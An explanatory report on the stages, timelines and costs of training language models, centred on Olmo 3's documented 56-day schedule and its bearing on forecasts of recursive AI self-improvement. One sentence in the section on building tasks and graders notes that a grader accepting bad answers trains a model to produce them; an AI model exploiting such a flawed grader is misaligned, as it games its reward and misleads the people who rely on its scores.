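# How long it takes to build, update and retrain an AI model, and what that means for forecasts of rapid self-improvement

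## What are the stages in making a model, and what is fixed at release?

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text, and often handles images or sound. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Programmers start with a network of simple units joined by billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. They then use a training process to change the weights until the network does its task well, instead of writing out its abilities line by line.

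Developers make a model in stages, some of which take weeks or months. After release, the weights normally stay the same until a new version replaces them. This matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps improve its successor and each round is faster than the last. If every round has to wait for a new model, the time it takes to make one could determine how fast AI improves.

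### From raw text to a base model

Developers begin by collecting web pages, reference works, computer code and other material. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful or poor-quality text and put the rest into a standard format. They measure the resulting training set in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes (roughly a short word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law by the company behind ChatGPT, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for that model.

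In pretraining, the model works through this text and predicts the next token at each point. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information about language, facts and code. It only continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

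Midtraining continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more selective set of data, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked examples, and produces a stronger base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later shaping of behaviour. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of midtraining as strengthening particular abilities, such as reasoning or handling long documents, while keeping the general ones intact. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, less than 2% as much, followed by a short stage on long documents.

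### From base model to public release

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools). It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model trains on requests paired with good answers that people or other AI models have written, until it responds to new requests in the same way. This produces a usable but unpolished assistant.

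Preference tuning uses two answers to the same request and a judgement about which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one and less likely to give answers like the worse one. Some of the judgements come from people. Anthropic hires crowd workers for this through outside platforms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. After tuning, the model's answers are closer to what the judges prefer in tone, length and helpfulness.

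In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without being given example answers. Researchers call each complete attempt a rollout. A computer program, a person or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to work through a problem at length before answering. The model produced by this stage is a candidate for release.

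Developers can depart from this conventional order. Ettinger and colleagues used all three methods in sequence for their main reasoning model, but also made a research version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

Testing therefore starts well before training ends. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and test them for abilities, faults and dangers. Anthropic also keeps a version without safeguards and has outside evaluators test different iterations of a model. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Large developers usually also publish a system card, a document describing how they tested the model.

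Developers give many models to their own staff first. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what people have authorised, before internal use could begin. Access was then restricted for a period before staff could use the model more widely as a coding agent. For self-improvement, the start of internal use matters more than the public launch, because a model can start helping with its successor as soon as researchers have access to it.

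Public release can be gradual too. When OpenAI announced its model in *GPT-6 Astra*, it gave a limited set of organisations access on the first day and promised access to paying subscribers and outside software developers over the following days.

### Frozen weights in a changing product

Talking to a model does not change its weights. The model processes the conversation so far, produces the next token and repeats. It does not learn from the conversation as a person would, although a developer may save conversations and use them to train a later model.

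Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that each model ID stands for one fixed set of weights and that an updated version gets a new ID. Some short names for older Claude models instead pointed to the most recent version. A program that used one of these names could switch to new weights overnight, even though the old weights had not changed.

Developers leave weights alone mainly for practical reasons. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on new text is often impractical for a large model and can damage what it already does well.

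People use a model through a product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a product usually includes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the user's first message. It may also give the model tools for searching the web or running code. Any memory is normally stored text that the software adds to the model's input when it seems relevant. Separate filters can block a request or an answer.

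These parts can make two products with the same weights behave differently. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Changes to request routing, safety filters or the method of picking each token can have smaller effects. Anthropic warns that they occasionally alter a model's observable behaviour while its weights stay the same.

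Frozen weights also give a model a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Information about later events has to come through the product, for example from a web search. A model's knowledge can become less reliable months before the cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months or years after it happens, so the training data contains less about the final months before the cutoff.

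Pęzik and colleagues estimated models' training cutoffs by putting 1,713 questions about news events to a range of models and looking for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly fell. For xAI's Grok-4, quality fell in late 2024, in line with the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024, although its output was November 2023 when prompted for the date. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two falls, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of the original pretraining data and the second the end of some later training. This is an inference from test scores, but it is a good reason not to treat a recent cutoff as proof of recent pretraining.

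The same caution applies to the dates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI collected web pages for it until about May 2026 and gives 6 August as the latest date of any data. The model went on sale in the European Union on 3 September, four weeks later. That is very little time for a full pretraining run on trillions of tokens, so the August data most likely entered at a late stage of training.

### Three different things called an update

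Companies and news reports use the word "update" for changes that differ enormously in the work they take.

A product update changes the software around the model without any training. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company periodically revises the instructions in its apps, and that these revisions do not apply to customers who use the model through its programming interface. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about a suspension of access to two other Claude models in June 2026. The passage explains that the suspension happened after Opus 5's training data ended, and tells the model how to answer questions about it. The app could then discuss the event correctly without any change to the model's weights. Product updates can also improve performance. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also revised the software of Codex, its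 coding agent, to make computer use faster.

Further training changes the weights but keeps the same base model. The developer takes an existing checkpoint and adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or training on newer text. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think this way, by continuing their best reinforcement-learning run after releasing Olmo 3. Developers who update a model this way skip the long first stage but still have to test the new version.

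Building a new base model means pretraining from scratch, usually with new data and often with a new design. According to OpenAI's disclosure, GPT-6 Astra is neither a modification nor a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which would make it a new base model.

A new version number can mean further training of an existing model or a new base model, and many developers do not say which. This makes it harder to judge the speed of AI development from release dates, because two launches a few months apart may or may not have a pretraining run between them.

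### Calendar time and chip time

Developers measure the length of a training stage in wall-clock time and in GPU-hours. Wall-clock time is the calendar time from start to finish. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip, running for one hour. A run on 1,000 chips for ten days uses 240,000 GPU-hours, and so does a run on 2,000 chips for five days. The chip bill is about the same for both, but the second run finishes five days sooner.

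Published costs are usually calculated from GPU-hours. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model. Readers can't tell from such a figure whether training took a week or a year. Ettinger and colleagues reported wall-clock time for Olmo 3 because they thought it better represented the resources involved.

More chips save calendar time when the work splits into independent pieces. During pretraining, thousands of chips can each process different passages at once. Whole runs can also happen in parallel. For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues tried four settings of the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the weights, in four simultaneous runs that each used 256 chips for 36 hours. Doing the runs one after another on 256 chips would have taken six days and used the same number of GPU-hours.

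Other work has to happen in order. Each adjustment in pretraining starts from the weights the previous one produced. The larger Olmo 3 model processed about 8 million tokens per adjustment and 5.5 trillion in total, which comes to more than 650,000 adjustments. More chips can speed up each adjustment, but only up to a point, because the chips must exchange their results before the next one can begin. Reinforcement learning has a similar constraint within each rollout, because each token the model writes depends on those before it.

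The stages run in order. Preference tuning starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint, and the final safety tests require the final weights. A developer with unlimited chips could try a hundred versions of each stage in parallel, but would still have to finish one stage before starting the next.

### Successive models overlap

That sequence applies to a single model, but a developer with enough staff and chips can work on several at once, preparing data for one while pretraining another and testing a third. If each model took nine months to make and the developer started a new one every three months, it would release one every three months after the first.

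Earlier models also contribute training data for later ones. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT where users' settings allowed this.

The interval that matters for self-improvement is therefore the generation time, from when one model starts to help with research to when its successor does, rather than the gap between releases. Generation time can be much longer than that gap because the development of successive models overlaps, and a new model's immediate successor may already be almost finished. How much the new model can still contribute to that successor depends on the kind of improvement it produces. A better reinforcement learning method can be used right away on a successor that has already completed pretraining, but a better pretraining method can't be used until the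 next base model is trained.

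## How long did each stage take in one fully documented case?

Olmo 3 Think 32B is one of the few models whose developer has published how long each training stage took. It has 32 billion weights and is the larger reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family. The Allen Institute for AI released it on 20 November 2025, along with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished checkpoint. The institute had dedicated a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 AI chips to the Olmo 3 family.

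The reported cost is $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. Running 1,024 chips for 56 days (1,344 hours) takes 1,376,256 chip-hours, which comes to $2,752,512. This is the price of the whole cluster for the whole period, although some stages used only part of the cluster.

| Stage | Elapsed time | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 9.5 days | 512 |
| Pretraining, second part | 35 days | 1,024 |
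| Midtraining | about 1.5 days | two runs of 512 |
| Training on long documents | about 1 day | 1,024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2 days | four runs of 256 |
| Preference tuning | about 2 days (the remainder of the nine days of post-training) | 64 per run |
| Reinforcement learning | about 5 days | 224 per run |

### The base model: 47 days

Pretraining alone took 44.5 days. For the first 9.5 days, it ran on only half of the 1,024-chip cluster. If doubling the chips had doubled the speed, that part would have taken less than five days on the full cluster.

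The run was also below full speed for a good part of its length. By the end of pretraining, each chip was processing 1,960 tokens a second. At that rate the full cluster would get through 5.5 trillion tokens in about 32 days, but the run used the equivalent of almost 40 full-cluster days. Crashes and other engineering problems explain some of the difference. Slower software early in the run may also have contributed, since the team was still speeding up some runs while they were under way. The original schedule ran to 5.93 trillion tokens, and stopping at 5.5 trillion saved about three days at the run's average pace.

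For midtraining, the developers ran two parallel runs on 100 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting weights. The base model's score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, higher than either run reached alone. In the next stage, they trained the model to handle documents of up to about 65,000 tokens, and its mathematics score fell to 61.4.

A day and a half of midtraining improved mathematics scores much more than its share of the timetable would suggest. The developers chose the midtraining data partly to improve mathematics and code, so a large gain on those tests is not surprising. The gain also depended on the six weeks of pretraining before midtraining.

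### Post-training: nine days

Pretraining was one long run with settings chosen in advance. In post-training, the developers ran each stage several times with different settings, because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work on a given base model.

The four simultaneous fine-tuning runs took 36 hours. Testing the results, merging weights and confirming the choice took about 12 more hours, a quarter of the stage's total time. The developers compared the candidates' benchmark scores, tried each on informal questions and then used a weighted average of two checkpoints.

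Preference tuning needed much less computation. A full set of runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, but cluster faults stretched the stage over several days. Reinforcement learning then took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. The team therefore lost at least one of the nine days of post-training to faults, and probably closer to two.

Each reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-weight model used 224 chips, less than a quarter of the cluster. Rollouts were generated on 160 chips, and the 64 used to update the weights were idle most of the time, waiting for rollouts. Better software can shorten this stage. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Think, it originally took about 15 days. When the team repeated it with improved software, it took six days and produced a model of similar quality.

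### What the 56 days leave out

The 56 days cover applying a finished recipe to the larger model. The developers had already worked out that recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer. They reused the smaller model's mix of reinforcement learning problems because they lacked the time and chips to develop a new one.

Most of the computation went into this earlier work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that training and developing the whole Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which experiments, searches for good settings and failed runs used 82%. That 82% would take about nine months on 1,024 chips. The calendar time could have been shorter, since many experiments can run side by side and some can overlap with the final pretraining run. For the speech model Moshi, final training took less than 4% of the project's computation, according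 to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

The 56 days also exclude data preparation. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) describes a collection of about 255 billion web documents. Filters for language, personal information and web address reduced it to 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 10 billion.

The team then had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It trained many tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on random mixtures and fitted a formula that predicted test scores from the mixture. It used the formula to find the best mixture for the real run. The available data kept changing during development, so the team had to revise the mixture too.

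AI models generated some of the post-training data. Morrison and colleagues report that generating this data and removing problems that were too easy to be useful took another 4.9 million GPU-hours. This work ran on a different type of chip, so its hours are not directly comparable with the others.

The 56-day timetable also ends before release. It includes the safety tests in the final evaluation, but not any further safety review before the launch. It gives little idea of how much human work the project took. Nathan Lambert, one of the technical leads, describes it in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025) as the institute's biggest project up to that point, with more than 60 authors and many support staff.

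### Olmo 3.1: three more weeks on the same base

After the November launch, the team resumed its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The institute released the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, on 12 December in an update to its original announcement, *Olmo 3: Charting a path through the model flow to lead open-source AI* (2025). The extra training used 112,896 GPU-hours, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, or 8% of the original $2.75 million.

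The two launches were only 22 days apart, so there must have been very little time for testing after training ended. But the developers could test checkpoints during the run.

The original model had received 750 rounds of reinforcement learning updates, and the new one reached 2,300. The table shows scores before reinforcement learning, at the first release and after the extension.

| Test | Before RL | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
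|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by another model) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

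The gains in mathematics and logic are several times the usual variation between repeated tests of the same model, while programming scores barely changed. The fall on GPQA is small enough to be chance. The fall on AlpacaEval is too large for that, and continues a decline that began in the first five days of reinforcement learning.

The largest gain was on IFBench, but the training problems used instructions from a set built to accompany that test, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of requests.

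The team stopped because it had run out of computing power, but scores were still rising, so a longer run might have improved the same base model further. In *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, an outside group, AIML-TUDA, later continued reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-weight model for 1,850 updates, or about one more pass through the original problems. Instruction following and safety improved, while reasoning stayed about the same.

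Olmo 3.1 is as important as the original timetable for forecasts of self-improvement. A developer who already has a good base model can skip the 47 days it took to make one and still get a noticeably better model. The developers could also have released an earlier checkpoint, with some of the gains, before the 21 days were over.

### How far this applies to frontier models

No developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) has published a comparable timetable. Olmo 3 is a good guide to the order of the stages and the kinds of delay in each, but not to how many days a frontier model takes.

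Olmo 3 was trained on a much smaller scale than leading companies' models. Its developers used about a thousand chips, rather than tens or hundreds of thousands. They pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, little more than half the minimum that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is the same size as Olmo 3 but trained on about six times as many tokens. At the same average pace, that much pretraining would have taken almost nine months on the institute's cluster. A company with more chips could finish far sooner, so the 47 days mostly reflect how much data and hardware the institute chose to use.

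The nine days of post-training are even harder to generalize to other models. Olmo 3 was trained to reason partly on examples generated by other developers' models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to copy from.

Olmo's rollouts also had a limit of 32,768 tokens and averaged more than 10,000. A model learning to work for hours on a software project would need much longer rollouts, and each attempt would take more time no matter how many chips were available. Nine days is therefore probably too low an estimate for post-training a frontier model.

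## What has to be done before the main run, and what does it cost?

Before pretraining can start, a developer has to assemble trillions of tokens of text and choose the model's design, data mix and training settings. Full-size runs are too expensive for trial and error, so developers base most of these decisions on much smaller experiments. Where spending figures are public, research and experiments usually cost more than the final run, but the published cost of a model often covers only the final run.

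### Preparing the data

Olmo 3 is again the best-documented example. Its developers built a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion from it.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, of which Ettinger and colleagues used 104 releases, up to the end of 2024. They also ran their own crawler, mainly on academic sites, and collected 238 million PDF files. The crawler followed websites' rules for automated visitors and did not bypass paywalls. Developers who want paywalled material have to license it. Licences can also restrict the use of ready-made datasets. One collection of rewritten mathematics pages worked well in tests, but it came with extra restrictions because Llama models had written it. The developers therefore made their own version with a different model.

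The next step is to extract the text. For web pages, software strips out the formatting code and keeps the readable text. PDFs are harder to convert, so the developers used a specialised tool called olmOCR. When it failed on a page, they used a simpler program, and they dropped any document that needed this for more than one page in 250.

Simple rules then removed most of the web documents by excluding known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. PDFs needed a separate check for personal information. A name and an employer are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement, so people helped decide which types of document to exclude, and AI models applied the resulting rules.

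The developers removed duplicates from the web pages in three passes. The first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, and the second removed near-copies, which made up 23% of what was left. The third deleted long passages that appeared on many pages, such as standard headers and footers, which accounted for another 14% of the text. Duplicates waste training time because models learn less and less from each repetition of a document.

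Some repetition is useful, though, if the text is good. The developers sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, using a small model that they had trained to recognise good text. They then left out the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final mix also repeated code and mathematics several times over:

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix |
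|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion |
| Mathematics web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX source | 21 billion | 51 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion |

Developers also have to keep test questions out of the training data, or a model may score well by remembering the answers. The Olmo 3 developers concentrated on midtraining and the long-document stage, because models seem to memorise most strongly near the end of training. Their software searched for short runs of words that matched a benchmark, then checked the text on either side. It found complete sets of test questions in some widely used public datasets. Scores on several tests fell after the matches were removed, so the earlier scores may have been too high. But the software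 also removed practice questions, and some of the fall may reflect less practice.

Ettinger and colleagues gave no durations for data preparation, but a few dates give a rough idea. A crawl of scientific and educational sites, which supplied just 5% of the midtraining data, ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The PDFs were ready much later than the other pretraining sources. But much of this work can overlap with training, and the developers were still testing midtraining data during pretraining.

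### Building tasks and graders

Developers also have to prepare reinforcement learning tasks, each with a grader that scores the model's attempts. For a mathematics problem, the grader can be a program that compares the model's answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it is usually a set of tests the code has to pass. Developers have to check the grader as carefully as the task, because a grader that accepts bad answers will train the model to produce them.

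Programs can create some tasks automatically. Ettinger and colleagues generated problems whose answers a Python program could check, had two OpenAI models solve them, and kept only the correct solutions. They used these solutions in midtraining, but checkable problems also suit reinforcement learning.

Training problems also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. Developers measure difficulty by having a model attempt each problem, often several times. Some of the computing used to prepare Olmo 3's post-training data went to this checking. Olmo 3's published timetable does not include designing the tasks and graders, and frontier developers do not publish their timetables. Tasks that take a model hours, such as a software project, probably need much more preparation than a mathematics problem, because someone has to build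 the files, tools and tests.

### Testing decisions on small models

Proxy models are small models that researchers use to make decisions about a large one. The Olmo 3 developers used tiny proxy models to choose their data mix, training about five for every category of data, each on 3 billion tokens. When new data arrived late, they froze the mix they had already chosen and treated it as a single category, so they needed fewer new runs to add the new data.

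Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, compared several ways of choosing a mix and reported the computing time that each kind of run took:

| Run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Proxy, 30 million weights | 0.2 |
| Proxy, 60 million weights | 0.7 |
| Proxy, 100 million weights | 1.7 to 2.6, depending on design |
| Target model, 1 billion weights | 233 |
| Target model, 4 billion weights | 1,700 |
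| Whole project | about 51,000 |

The whole project used about 220 times as much computing time as one 1-billion-weight run, and about a third of that went to preliminary work and failed jobs. The project compared research methods, with 44 target models, so a developer choosing a single mix would need far less. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, a 4-billion-weight model takes 2,500 GPU-hours to train, and choosing its mix with 512 of the smallest proxies would add about 100 GPU-hours, or 4%. The proxies can be trained in parallel, so with a chip for each, they could all finish in about 12 minutes.

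Dividing the data more finely takes much more compute. When Baniecki and colleagues used 288 categories instead of 24, they trained 1,024 60-million-weight proxies for each sampling method. That took about 700 GPU-hours, three times as many as training the 1-billion-weight model.

Finding a better mix can easily be worth this work. On a basic programming test, a 4-billion-weight model trained on the LinMix mix solved 44% of the problems, compared with 30% after the same amount of training on data in its natural proportions. Two older methods did not improve the result on that test, and one of them, RegMix, lowered the score on a mathematics test from 21.4% to 13.5%. Each method had 512 proxies. A developer who relied on RegMix here would have discovered the lower score only after the full run.

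Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, for several reasons. Very small models do no better than guessing on many mathematics and programming tests, so researchers cannot use their scores to tell which data is better. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability their small models gave to the correct answers, which can rise long before a model gets any questions right. Even with this measure, the difference between two data mixes may be too small to distinguish from chance.

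A proxy can train on a small, valuable category of data without repeating it, but a model that needs a thousand times as many tokens may have to repeat the same text many times. A mix that works in one training stage also may not help in another. When the Olmo 3 developers tried their optimised pretraining proportions for web pages in midtraining, they found no improvement over the natural proportions.

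Baniecki and colleagues found that predictions from 30-million-weight models ranked data mixes for 100-million-weight models almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.95. This is encouraging, but the increase in size was only about threefold. They also trained each target model just once, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences between methods. The jump was much bigger for Olmo 3, whose largest small-scale data experiments used 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the computation in the 32-billion-weight pretraining run.

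Developers reduce the risk by testing promising ideas again at a larger scale. For midtraining, the Olmo 3 developers usually began with a short run on 10 billion tokens, half from the dataset they were testing and half from ordinary web pages. They made 80 such runs on 25 sources of mathematics data and kept five of the sources. They then combined the best datasets of every kind and tested the combinations in five rounds of full-length midtraining runs.

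These short runs can catch serious mistakes with little compute. In one, the developers included the markers that separate the turns of a chat in the training data. The model began writing the markers in its answers, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 49% to zero, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek's well-known cost figure for V3 leaves out the work done before the main run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pretraining took just under two months on 2,048 chips and accounts for $5.328 million of the total. Training on long documents adds $238,000 and post-training only $10,000.

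DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Because it is a rental price for chips, it also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek had already tested two main parts of the design in its previous model, V2. V3 also learned to reason partly from a model in the company's R1 series, and the $10,000 for post-training excludes the cost of training that model. The total is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of running the finished recipe once more, but a poor guide to the cost of developing it.

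### Final runs as a share of research spending

Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published with Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Their analysis covers spending on computing power for research and development, but not the cost of running models for customers.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
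|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. For most models, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final run from the computation it used, the speed the chips probably achieved and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They compared each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because companies pay for training before release.

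OpenAI's total is less certain, because it comes from press reports about documents for investors. Those documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024 and spread the cost of research computing over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, but if it was three, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up about 8% of it.

The largest final run in OpenAI's figures was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Combining all the low estimates gives a cost of about $130 million. Combining all the high ones gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

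MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total includes computing services from other companies but not hardware it owned, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The analysis also gives two different ranges for how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Still, final runs would make up half of the spending only if the estimate were too low by a factor of two for MiniMax, four for Z.ai and five for OpenAI.

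The rest of the money covered preparation for the released models, basic research, and models that the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Olmo 3 had a similar split, with development taking 4.6 times as much computation as the final training. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of the institute's models, estimated that development had only about half the environmental impact of training. Morrison and colleagues say the resources needed for development are growing quickly as post-training becomes more complex.

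### How quickly costs are rising

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most computation-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% range 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years. The estimates include staff, who along with chips were the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

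That finding describes the period up to 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs. This fits two other trends on the same page. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

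Research spending can rise even when the final run gets smaller. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop when experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Repeating a model and making a better one

A developer that only wants to repeat Olmo 3 can skip most of this work, because the data and code are published. It could train a 32-billion-weight model about as good as the original for roughly the same $2.75 million, though its engineers would also need time to get the software working on their own chips.

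Leading companies keep most of their recipes secret, but competitors can still learn from papers and rumours, or by training on a leading model's answers. Knowing that something is possible can also save a lot of searching. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share looks higher than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence from these three companies is inconclusive.

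A developer who wants a better model than any that exists has to pay to test ideas, including the ones that fail. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $9 on other research computing for every $1 it spent on final training runs, so halving the cost of those runs would have saved it only about 5% of the total. AI systems trying to improve on their own design would have to do the same kind of testing.

The final run can take up a much larger share of the calendar time than of the cost, because it can't be split into parts that run in parallel, as small experiments can. It can take months even when it uses only a tenth of the budget.

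## What sets the length of a pretraining run?

A pretraining run lasts as long as the chips need to do the arithmetic. Developers count the work in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and can estimate the time from two short formulas:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

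Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight that each token requires. Making a prediction takes two, because the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Training Olmo 3 took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion weights × 5.5 trillion tokens). Its H100 chips have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision the developers used. The 44.5-day run used about 3.5 billion chip-seconds, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, so utilisation was about 30%. At 100% utilisation, the full cluster would have finished in 12 days.

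Ettinger and colleagues give a higher figure, 41%, for the speed of the run once their software was working well. Crashes and slower stretches explain most of the difference. The rest is probably because the factor of 6 leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one with 375 billion weights that uses about 23 billion for each token. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only twice as much as Olmo 3 took, although the model is almost twelve times as large.

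Doubling the chips cuts the time by less than the 50% the formula gives, because utilisation falls as the cluster grows. Beyond a certain size, extra chips barely help.

### Larger batches, up to a point

Each training step splits a batch of text across the chips and adjusts the weights once. A larger batch keeps more chips busy and lets the run get through the same text in fewer steps.

But a batch is only a sample of the training data. A larger sample gives a better estimate of how to adjust the weights, and once the estimate is good, more text adds little. Researchers call the point where returns start to diminish the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe the effect with a formula from earlier research:

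progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. With a batch ten times larger, spread over ten times as many chips, each step makes 91% of the maximum, so the run is less than twice as fast.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly. They continued training from checkpoints of earlier Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using several batch sizes for each checkpoint. They then found the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. During training, the critical size rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. An older method, which estimates the critical size from how much the suggested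 weight adjustments vary within a batch, gave figures several orders of magnitude too low.

Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as training goes on. When Merrill and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-weight model, it reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

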